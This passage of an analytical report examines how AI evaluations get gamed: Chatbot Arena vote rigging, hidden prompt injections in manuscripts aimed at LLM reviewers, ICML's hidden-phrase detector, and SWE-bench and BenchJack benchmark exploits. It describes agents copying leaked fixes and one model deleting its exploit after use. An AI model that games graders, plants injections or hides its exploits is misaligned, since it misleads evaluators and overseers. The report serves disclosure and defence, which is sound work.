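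Something like this may have happened here. Huang's team had waited about four months and Min's about three when Zhao's paper appeared, and both published in the following month. They may also have been working to the same deadline, since both teams' papers appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The papers' acceptance suggests that teams lose less credit by coming second than they fear.

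The operators were in the best position to prevent a race. By September 2024 they had heard from two teams that might not have known about each other. They could have put the teams in touch and proposed a common publication date, but none of the three papers mentions such an offer.

### What the operators changed

Huang's team reported in January 2025 that the operators were adding user logins and a bot check called reCAPTCHA. But a month earlier, Zhao's team had listed reCAPTCHA among the site's existing defences and said its program had got past the check. On 27 May 2025, nine months after the first report, the site, then called LMArena, published a policy that listed seven safeguards, including the bot checks, daily vote limits and a delay before each new leaderboard so that staff could correct problems. Logins were still only planned, and would be optional.

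The operators' clearest response was a filter, added on 17 September 2025, that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the aim was to exclude people who voted arbitrarily, a problem Zhao's team had simulated with random votes. The entry doesn't include any reference to the three papers or the number of votes removed. In January 2026 the operators began applying their other filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's name, and the rankings barely changed.

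Public criticism of a different problem led to a quicker change. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and release only the best. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that Meta had also come under scrutiny that month for entering a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters, which reached second place. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users took it for the public release.

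The operators disputed much of the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. By the formula above, 11 points raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. Still, the May policy already required a "provisional" label on models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once, until 2,000 fresh votes came in. A label is much easier to add than a login system, which might also drive away honest visitors, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity works better than a private report. But companies could gain rank within the rules, which gives them less reason to risk rigging votes.

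There is no confirmed case of vote rigging on Chatbot Arena. In Huang's paper, the operators said they knew of no attempts. Their statement is weak evidence, because Min's team found that some rigged votes are hard to detect. One anonymous forum user claimed to have won at least $10,000 on prediction markets by rigging the ranking. The operators answered that their defences filter out such votes, but did not say whether they had found this user's votes.

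The site, now called Arena, reveals less about its votes than it did in 2025. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. By 30 April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it promised only "a fraction" of its data. This gives people who want to manipulate the rankings less information to plan with, but it may also prevent outsiders from repeating the three teams' simulations on recent votes. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't list safeguards or specify whether voters must log in. It allows a model onto the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, compared with a usual 3,000 in May 2025. Huang's results suggest that this makes new entries easier to move in the rankings, although Arena says most models collect more votes.

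Arena has also added leaderboards that rely less on votes. One ranks agents by how they behave in real sessions. Since October 2026, Arena has used an LLM judge to decide when an agent has made a mistake on the command line, which makes this part of the site an automated grader. Two weeks earlier, the operators had found a flaw in another of its scores, which rewarded models for fixing mistakes after a user corrected them. Models had more chances to score if they made more mistakes, and earned nothing for getting things right the first time. Arena explained the flaw publicly when it announced the new formula, and had no reason to delay because the fix was already in place.

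## Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers

No one has confirmed a case of vote rigging on Chatbot Arena, so it is hard to tell whether the papers about it helped anyone cheat. But some researchers did use another exploit from the same period, hiding instructions in their scientific manuscripts that asked any language model reviewing them for praise. Reporters exposed the practice in July 2025, after the idea had appeared in a social media post and a research paper.

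### Where the idea came from

Computer science conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission, score it and write a report. The work is unpaid, and some reviewers give the paper to a language model and submit what it writes. *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* (Wu, 2025) cites a Stanford University estimate that AI wrote up to about 17% of the sentences in 50,000 computer science reviews from 2023 and 2024.

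Models that review papers share the weakness that Zheng and colleagues exploited in LLM judges, so an author can target them by hiding an instruction in the manuscript, formatted so that people overlook it. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting instructions in material that a language model will read. The instruction has no effect if the reviewer reads the paper without using a model.

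People had used hidden text to manipulate AI systems before it appeared in manuscripts. Lin (2025) recounts in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants then hid text in their CVs to sway screening software.

In November 2024, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, applied the idea to peer review. He suggested on social media that authors getting harsh reviews from language models consider hiding "some extra guidance for the LLM" in their papers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. On 2 December, a research team that wanted to show AI reviewing was unsafe published *Are We There Yet?* (2024), which measured how well hidden text worked and printed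 an example. The models' reviews agreed with the planted content up to 90% of the time, while their agreement with human reviews fell from 53% to 16%.

### What reporters and Lin found

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported finding 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The number of institutions is probably higher because Nature counted every author's affiliation.

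Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also found 18 papers in a keyword search on 7 July. He sorted their hidden texts into four types. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three gave the model a detailed outline of the review it should write. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing.

Lin calls the 18 a lower bound because an author could send the hidden text to a conference and post a clean copy online, which the count would miss. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* that some authors had recently replaced their manuscripts with clean versions. The site keeps earlier versions, so the hidden text can still be found.

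Lin printed every hidden text in full and identified the manuscripts. This gave people who wanted to manipulate AI reviewers something to copy, but the texts were already public. Conferences could use the list to screen submissions, and other researchers could test the same texts on AI reviewers.

### What the authors said

A KAIST professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw their paper from ICML. A Waseda professor defended the hidden text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the text affects only people who break the rules. According to Wu, Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University, a co-author of two of the papers, said that a colleague had inserted the text without his knowledge.

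The fullest defence of hidden instructions comes from an anonymous author whom the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviewed for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. This author believed that a reviewer had used a language model to reject an earlier paper, and the editors had not found a replacement reviewer. The author compared the hidden text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

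Lin rejects the comparison. A neutral or absurd instruction would be enough to reveal that a reviewer used AI, but the instructions in all 18 papers would benefit their authors if followed. Mamano raised the same point. The author agreed that a harmless instruction would have been wiser, but added that a reviewer who noticed an absurd result could easily work around it. That objection to absurd instructions is fair, but it doesn't justify asking for praise, because an unobtrusive phrase could also reveal AI use.

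Lin classifies hiding instructions to AI reviewers as a questionable research practice, a category of misbehaviour less serious than fraud. He chose this category partly because motives probably ranged from naive copying to deliberate manipulation.

### How much hidden text changes a review

Results vary widely on how well hidden instructions work. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested them on 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The topics the reviews praised and criticised hardly changed.

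Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, found much larger effects for some models. They picked 100 papers at random from submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They gave each paper one of four hidden texts taken from real manuscripts, and five models reviewed each version three times. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

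| Reviewing model | No hidden text | Least and most effective hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 and 8.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 and 9.86 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 and 6.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.17 and 7.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 6.96 and 9.61 |

The text that worked best on one model did not always work best on another, so an author who didn't know which model a reviewer would use could not count on the largest rises. The experiment gave the models text extracted from the file, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a model given images of the pages instead would not see the hidden instruction.

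Other experiments mostly fall between these results. In *MMReview* (2025), scores typically rose by one to two points, and models that received images as well as text were less affected. However, it put the instruction in the request to the model, whereas a dishonest author would hide it in the manuscript. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested hidden text from a real manuscript on two rejected ICLR papers, which are too few to generalise from. Over five runs per paper, GPT-4o gave them average ratings of 8.7 and 8 but still listed their weaknesses.

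The most recent test, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), reports large score increases for several models and much greater resistance in the GPT-5 family. It used papers that the models had originally scored below 8. If a model's scores vary between readings, some of those papers would have scored higher on a second reading anyway, so the effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

The effect of hidden text also depends on what the reviewer asks for. It made no difference when Lin explicitly asked for critical comments. Zhou and colleagues had some success asking the model to look for hidden instructions, although an attacker who expected this defence could partly get around it.

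Even without hidden instructions, all five models gave Zhou's 100 papers a higher average score than the 5.12 they had received from human reviewers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden texts could bring acceptance rates up to 100%, but that many models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers. These results weaken the argument that hidden instructions are self-defence. An individual author may well have suffered from a harsh AI review, but on average an author would gain from a reviewer who used one of these models.

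The benefit to an author also depends on how many reviewers paste the paper into a model. If a share s of reviews come from such reviewers and hidden text raises each of those ratings by d points, the average rating rises by

s × d

points on average. Zhen Xiang, one of the researchers behind *Are We There Yet?*, told Wu that perhaps one paper in ten gets at least one ChatGPT review. With four reviewers and one such review per affected paper, s is 2.5%, so a two-point effect would add 0.05 points to the average paper. For the one paper in ten that does get an AI review, the gain is half a point, which could decide a borderline case. Few authors would knowingly risk their reputation for this, but it costs almost nothing to try if they expect nobody to look.

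### How conferences responded

ICML's organisers learned about the hidden instructions about a week before the 2025 conference, after they had chosen the papers. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July, they called hidden text scientific misconduct if it is meant to obtain a favourable review from a language model. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not reject those papers, because the authors had probably already arranged their travel. Instead, they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board.

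A major conference later rejected a paper by Mamano's interviewee for misconduct before reviewers had read it, although the conference's rules did not explicitly mention hidden text. The author concluded that the organisers must be scanning submissions.

The ICML statement allowed hidden text intended to detect reviewers who use AI, and in 2026 the organisers used such text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

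The organisers then prepared a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's file telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so a person would almost never use the right pair by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

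The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Of these people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. ICML also deleted the 795 reviews. It removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews because more than half of each person's reviews had failed the check.

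The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The check missed some misuse because models didn't always follow the hidden instruction and reviewers could edit what the model wrote. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

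For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead checked more than 75,000 reviews with two AI-text detectors and alerted the senior researchers in charge of a paper when both detectors classified one of its reviews as entirely AI-written (ICLR, 2026). Detectors make mistakes, so the organisers treated an alert as only one sign of a poor review. ICML's method gives much stronger evidence against an individual reviewer, which matters if the penalty is rejection of that reviewer's own paper.

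### A detector that works only if people don't look

ICML's random phrases are a little like the replaceable key that Kerckhoffs recommended, since no reviewer can guess them and the organisers can draw new ones for every paper. But the organisers have to put the phrases in the file they send to the reviewer, so anyone who knows about the method can look for the instruction and delete it.

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the check is easy to avoid, especially once people know about it, as they did for almost the whole review period. It still caught hundreds of reviewers, perhaps because people who paste a paper into a chatbot to save time don't inspect the file. The method therefore finds careless reviewers but provides little evidence of how many careful ones broke the same rule.

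NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tried to keep more of its method secret. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned language models, and the organisers hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who did. They told The Transmitter that discussing the details would make the check less effective (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

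This secrecy could have harmed innocent authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, converts papers into another format to read them, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected the first paper. He reversed the rejection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. A reviewer who found one instruction and looked no further might have let the rejection stand. The organisers told people who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but this didn't help authors whose reviewers didn't report it.

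Another reviewer, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If NeurIPS used one instruction for many papers, a single online post could reveal it. The telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes are also ordinary enough for a person to write, so finding them in a review would be weaker evidence than finding one of ICML's random pairs.

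Project Zero separates warning from explanation, and doing the same would have helped here. NeurIPS could have told all reviewers that some hidden text came from the organisers and should not count against a paper, while keeping the phrases private. That would have alerted some rule-breakers, but ICML's results suggest that many would have broken the rules anyway.

### Did publicity spread the method?

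Press reports often trace the practice to Lorraine's post, though cautiously. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Nature, writes that the trend "may have started" there, and The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) says it "appears to have originated" there. Neither report shows that any of the authors had read the post.

The dates of the known manuscripts are better evidence. Lin's list shows which version of each manuscript contained hidden text. For first versions, the identifier also shows the month they were posted, and Smithsonian magazine gives the date of one revised version.

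| When the version with hidden text appeared | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 |
| January 2025 | 2 |
| February 2025 or later | 1 |
| May 2025 | 4 |
| June 2025 | 5 |
| Unknown (revisions of papers first posted between December 2022 and August 2024) | 5 |

All 13 manuscripts with a known date or earliest month appeared after Lorraine's post, as we would expect if authors learned the trick from the post or from *Are We There Yet?* a few weeks later. But complaints about AI-written reviews were also becoming common, and such reviews could have led authors to the same idea independently. The cluster in May and June may partly reflect the spring NeurIPS submission deadline. The five undated revisions could have appeared before or after the post.

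Some authors could have come up with the trick on their own. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls it "an obvious extension" of hiding instructions in CVs, and Keuper thinks it probably occurred to many authors. Anyone who knew about the CV trick and suspected that a reviewer was using ChatGPT knew enough to think of it.

The wording, however, suggests copying. Lin and Mamano both noticed that many of the texts were identical or nearly identical, and Mamano's interviewee got the idea from a post on X but didn't say which one. Lin's search for particular phrases would have missed people who invented their own wording, so copying looks more common than it was. Short texts might also match by chance, since they used stock phrases that people had been trying on chatbots for years.

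The hidden text in the three manuscripts with a detailed outline matches the example printed in *Are We There Yet?*, and it is too long for the match to be chance. Two of the manuscripts first appeared in May and June 2025, months after that paper, and the third is an undated revision. Their authors may have copied the text from a colleague or another post, but the wording almost certainly originated in the paper. This is good evidence that gamers used a published exploit, and much stronger than the evidence about Lorraine's post.

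The paper probably helped its copiers only a little, though. It saved them the trouble of writing an instruction, but they could have written one that worked about as well. In Zhou's experiment, one of the shorter texts raised ratings more than the long one did with four of the five models. The paper could have reported the same measurements without printing the text. That would have prevented this copying, but people would probably still have hidden instructions in their papers.

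Press coverage can't have caused the cases that Nikkei Asia found, because they predate its report, and Lin's search came only six days later. Coverage may have spread the method afterwards, since the reports explained the idea to many people who had never heard of it and quoted parts of the hidden texts. But readers also learned that universities were investigating and that conferences regarded the trick as misconduct. Some models may even have learned to recognise the trick from the publicity. When a Dutch news agency tested it in August 2025, ChatGPT identified one paper as already notorious, according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* in Cursor, the newspaper of Eindhoven University of Technology.

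Counting public manuscripts with hidden instructions after July 2025 would not show whether the coverage encouraged or deterred authors. People learned from the same reports both to hide instructions and to remove them before posting a paper online, so the public count could fall while the practice grew. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) searched 4.3 million versions of arXiv papers for information that authors had left in by accident. A similar search for hidden instructions could still help with the earlier period, by dating the five unknown revisions and looking for cases before November 2024.

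Gelman proposed that conferences search their old submissions instead, which would also catch authors who later posted copies without the hidden instructions. ICML's 2025 statement reports a handful of cases among accepted papers but no total for all submissions. Counts from each deadline since 2023 would show whether hidden instructions became more common after November 2024, and again after July 2025. It would rarely be clear where an author got the idea, unless the instruction's wording matched a published example.

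## Coding and agent benchmarks: open bug reports and an automated exploit finder

Most coding benchmarks are open-source projects with a public page for bug reports. Anyone who finds a flaw in the grader can post it there in a few minutes. The maintainers and the public see the report at the same time, so an ordinary bug report amounts to full disclosure. A flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that most AI companies quoted in their launch announcements, was disclosed this way in September 2025. Eight months later, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released a tool that searches for such flaws automatically, along with working exploits for ten benchmarks.

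### A leak reported in public

The copies of software projects in SWE-bench's test environment still held records of later changes, sometimes including the fix the model was supposed to write. Some agents looked up these records. Jacob Kahn, of Meta's AI research lab FAIR, reported this on the benchmark's public issue page in early September 2025.

The maintainers already had code to remove the later records, but it had missed some. Within about two weeks they had a fix and were distributing new test environments. In an online discussion, team members said that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, which was why they had not noticed it in the many logs they had read. They also said they were building a website for searching the logs, which people previously had to download in bulk.

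One maintainer said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents. That was plausible, but a reader pointed out that the team had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs. CAISI's lower bound of 0.1% for this kind of cheating is consistent with the maintainer's view. That rate equals half a task in 500, which is too little to change most rankings.

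Other leaks have affected scores more. According to NIST, models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked them from reaching Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored.

A private report about SWE-bench would have gained little, because the agents had found the later fixes without help from any publication and the maintainers needed only days or weeks to respond. A public report also reaches people who run their own copies of a benchmark, whom the maintainers may not know. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, runs its own copy. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it deletes everything in a project's history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access during the test.

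The AI coding company Poolside found the same kind of leak in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, while testing its own models. It contacted the benchmark's maintainers and the team behind Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks, and submitted fixes to both. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* calls both teams "extremely responsive". Including fixes with the report probably helped, since it left the maintainers with less to do.

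After Poolside closed the leak by removing the later records, its agents looked for the original projects and their fixes on the internet. Poolside considered blocking the website that hosts them but found this difficult in practice.

### Outsiders correct an 81.4% score

In early January 2026, four months after Kahn's report, the same flaw produced a much larger error. The developer IQuestLab had released IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that anyone can download, and announced that it solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which would have put a fairly small newcomer level with the best commercial models. IQuestLab also published the logs of its test runs.

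Outsiders read the logs and saw that the model, IQuest Coder, had been looking up later fixes, which IQuestLab had not removed before running the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers this way. The product-launch website Product Hunt gives a score of 76.2% on its page *IQuest Coder*, but doesn't describe it as a correction.

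The two corrections give very different scores. A score of 81.4% means the model solved 407 of 500 tasks. If it copied a quarter of those, removing them leaves about 305, or 61%. A score of 76.2% means 381 tasks, only 26 fewer than the original. If that score comes from a new run with the leak closed, the model must have solved most of the copied tasks by itself the second time. Some of the runs that looked at later changes may also not have depended on them. Removing every suspicious pass therefore gives something close to a minimum, and only a new run can show what the model can do without the leak.

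The episode is good evidence for publishing logs, because without them outsiders would have had an improbable score and no way to explain it. It also shows that publishing logs can expose a developer to embarrassment it would avoid by withholding them. Several people who discussed the case credited IQuestLab for its openness and assumed that it had made a beginner's mistake. That seems fair, since a company that knew its model was copying answers would be very unlikely to publish the proof.

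There is little reason to think Kahn's report taught the model to cheat. IQuestLab had trained the model on how real projects change over time, so it may have learned to look through a project's history from that training. The report could have warned IQuestLab, but someone new to a benchmark may not read its old bug reports.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and choosing 500 that seemed sound. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which is the leak of later fixes.

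The first was that many tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the task never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task never requests | 18.8% |
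| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI had picked tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Wang and colleagues mention the audit in their introduction but describe the faulty tests as ones that incorrect solutions could pass, which is the reverse of what OpenAI found. The faulty tests make models look worse than they are and cheating makes them look better, so someone who sees only the final score can't tell how far the two errors cancel out.

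The second reason was that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone.

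An embargo would have been pointless for this flaw, because maintainers cannot remove a published fix from models that have already memorized it. As proof, OpenAI published a few of the fixes that models had reproduced, but these had been public for years, so this gave very little help to anyone trying to game the benchmark.

OpenAI also had something to gain from retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, especially those with open models. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorized the answers.

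OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within months. The best models' score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an AI-assisted review had found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers had found 249. Many again had tests that were too strict, but some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which someone gaming the benchmark could exploit. The AI-assisted review listed weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. The gap suggests that AI reviewers still miss many such faults or judge them more leniently.

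### An AI that looks for exploits

By then, Wang and colleagues had attacked SWE-bench Pro in another way. They had built their first exploit by hand, against SWE-bench Verified, after reading the bug report about IQuest-Coder. They then reviewed other published cases of cheating, sorted the causes into eight classes, and built BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to search a benchmark for these kinds of flaws.

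BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where anything the tested agent controls can reach the grader. It then goes through the eight classes and lists the flaws it finds, with their severity and the tasks they affect. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and keeps revising it to cover more tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure. It can't change the benchmark beforehand, and it can use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

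In May 2026 the team published results for ten benchmarks that cover programming, machine learning, web browsing, desktop software and computer networks. On nine of them, BenchJack's exploits got credit for at least 90% of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws.

The number of flaws is less informative than it sounds. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough to produce a perfect score. The exploits prove that some of the flaws are real, but Wang and colleagues don't report checking all 219 by hand.

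The near-perfect scores show what someone deliberately gaming these benchmarks could get. They don't show that published scores are false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to construct. To learn how much cheating has inflated a particular score, someone still has to read the logs, as outsiders did with IQuest-Coder.

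The team turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no items for benchmark developers. The table gives an example of the advice for each class.

| Class of flaw | Example of the checklist's advice |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader somewhere the agent can't reach |
| The agent can get at the answers | Keep reference answers out of the agent's files |
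| The grader runs the agent's output as code | Treat the output as data and check its format first |
| An LLM judge can mistake the agent's text for instructions | Mark off the agent's text, and check verdicts against fixed rules |
| The grader matches text too loosely | Test it on wrong answers that ought to fail |
| The scoring rules have gaps | Submit empty answers, which should score zero |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered | Confirm that the scoring scripts are unchanged before running them |
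| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Grant only what the task requires |

Most of this is standard advice in software security, and a designer could follow much of it in an afternoon. The test with empty answers is especially easy to run, but it would not catch everything. Zheng's null model did no work either, but it won because the text it submitted was carefully written.

Under two of the 30 items, designers should attack their own benchmark before releasing it. Wang told Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that traditional software development had an explicit design stage and that many agent benchmarks skip it.

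### How well the repairs held

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair all ten benchmarks. For each one, they gave a coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws and had it patch the benchmark. Almost every patch cut the success rate of the exploit it was written for to nearly zero. A maintainer who tested only those exploits would have concluded that the problem was solved.

But the team ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, and it found new exploits for all ten.

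| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before the patch | Tasks exploited after the patch and a new search |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena (computer networks) | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench (programming and other skills) | 90% | 90% |
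| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE (long programming tasks) | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four patches cut the exploitable share by more than half. The team repeated the patching and searching on those four benchmarks, for three rounds in all. The exploitable share fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The abstract describes this as a fall "from near 100%", which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at about a third.

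According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch would hold was the source of the grader's input. A patch can permanently close a particular gap if a separate system produces that input out of the agent's reach, but when the agent and grader run in the same environment, the agent can usually find something else to alter. For example, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified pose similar tasks, but the patch for Pro separated the agent from the grader more thoroughly, and 23% of its tasks remained exploitable, compared with 80% for Verified.

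This is a reasonable explanation, but it rests on only ten benchmarks, and the team proposed it after seeing the results. MLE-bench doesn't fit it well. Its patch moved the private answers out of the agent's environment, but the exploitable share did not change because the agent could still work out the answers from public data, which separation can't prevent.

A result of zero means that BenchJack stopped finding exploits, but it doesn't prove that none exist. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. Better agents have come out since May 2026, so anyone relying on the patched versions would want to run a new search with a current one.

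A patch can also reduce cheating by making the benchmark worse. One of the OSWorld patches gives an automatic zero on certain tasks where the agent could influence the expected answer. This stops cheating on those tasks, but an agent that completes them honestly also gets zero. On MLE-bench, the second exploit failed on only one competition, because the patched grader no longer awards a gold medal there for a perfect score. Wang and colleagues list that change among the repairs that worked. They don't report testing the patched benchmarks on honest solutions, so it is unclear how many correct answers the new versions reject. ETS ran its detector for nonsense essays on more than 400,000 real ones to check how often it wrongly flagged them.

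### Embargoes when the design is the flaw

It is unclear what an embargo achieves when patches don't hold. An embargo that ended with the first patch would have ended while most tasks on six of the ten benchmarks were still open to exploits. It could also have done harm. Once the maintainer announced a fix, readers would have trusted the scores again, and the published patch would have shown people gaming the benchmarks where to look next, much as software patches do for attackers.

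For the four better-designed benchmarks, a conventional embargo makes sense if it covers more than one round of repair. If a volunteer maintainer needed, say, a month to write a patch, test it and have someone search for exploits again, the three rounds in the experiment would fit into Project Zero's 90 days. The embargo should end early only if a search for new exploits fails, since the failure of the old exploit proved almost nothing in these tests.

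The other six need a new design, in most cases one that separates the grader from the agent. That may take many months, if the maintainers have the resources to do it at all. If the finder waits for the redesign, the embargo may never end, and people will keep choosing models based on unreliable scores. If the embargo expires after the usual 90 days, the exploit becomes public while the benchmark is still vulnerable to it.

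An early warning like Project Zero's would work better here, with the exploit kept private until a new version of the benchmark is ready or a fixed date passes. People who game benchmarks would learn from the warning that this one is worth attacking, and some would probably succeed with a modern coding agent. But the eight classes come from cases that were already public, so the exploit would not have stayed secret for long anyway.

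Unlike browser vendors, maintainers can also check for cheating afterwards and withdraw a score. A leaderboard could accept only entries with complete logs and have people or AI reviewers search the logs for the known exploit. This requires no redesign, could start the same week, and would have caught IQuest-Coder. It works less well against an agent that hides the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Mythos model deleted its exploit after using it, so the logs have to be kept where the agent can't edit them.

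### Releasing the tool and ten exploits

Wang and colleagues released nearly everything. Their paper describes the exploits in detail, includes their code, explains how BenchJack got past each patch, and reproduces the instructions that direct the tool. The tool is also public, and one version runs inside an ordinary coding agent with a single command, which makes it a product hazard in Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms.

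The paper does not mention notifying the maintainers of the ten benchmarks. It describes the patches as "merged or proposed" without saying where, so some maintainers may have received them. Maintainers could also have learned of the work before the paper appeared. In April 2026 the team published a blog post about exploits for eight benchmarks, and Buntz reported that BenchJack was already listed on Wang's public GitHub profile. The OSWorld exploit covered 73% of that benchmark's tasks in April and all of them in the May paper. Neither Buntz's article nor the paper includes a response from a maintainer.

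In its statement on possible harms, the team accepts that people could use BenchJack to cheat on public leaderboards or attack the computers that run benchmarks. It proposes that designers reduce this risk by using the checklist and the tool to find and patch flaws early. This is sound for a new benchmark or for one of the four that responded well to repair. The argument is weakest for the other six, where the exploits are most useful to cheaters, because the team's own experiment shows that patching doesn't remove the danger.

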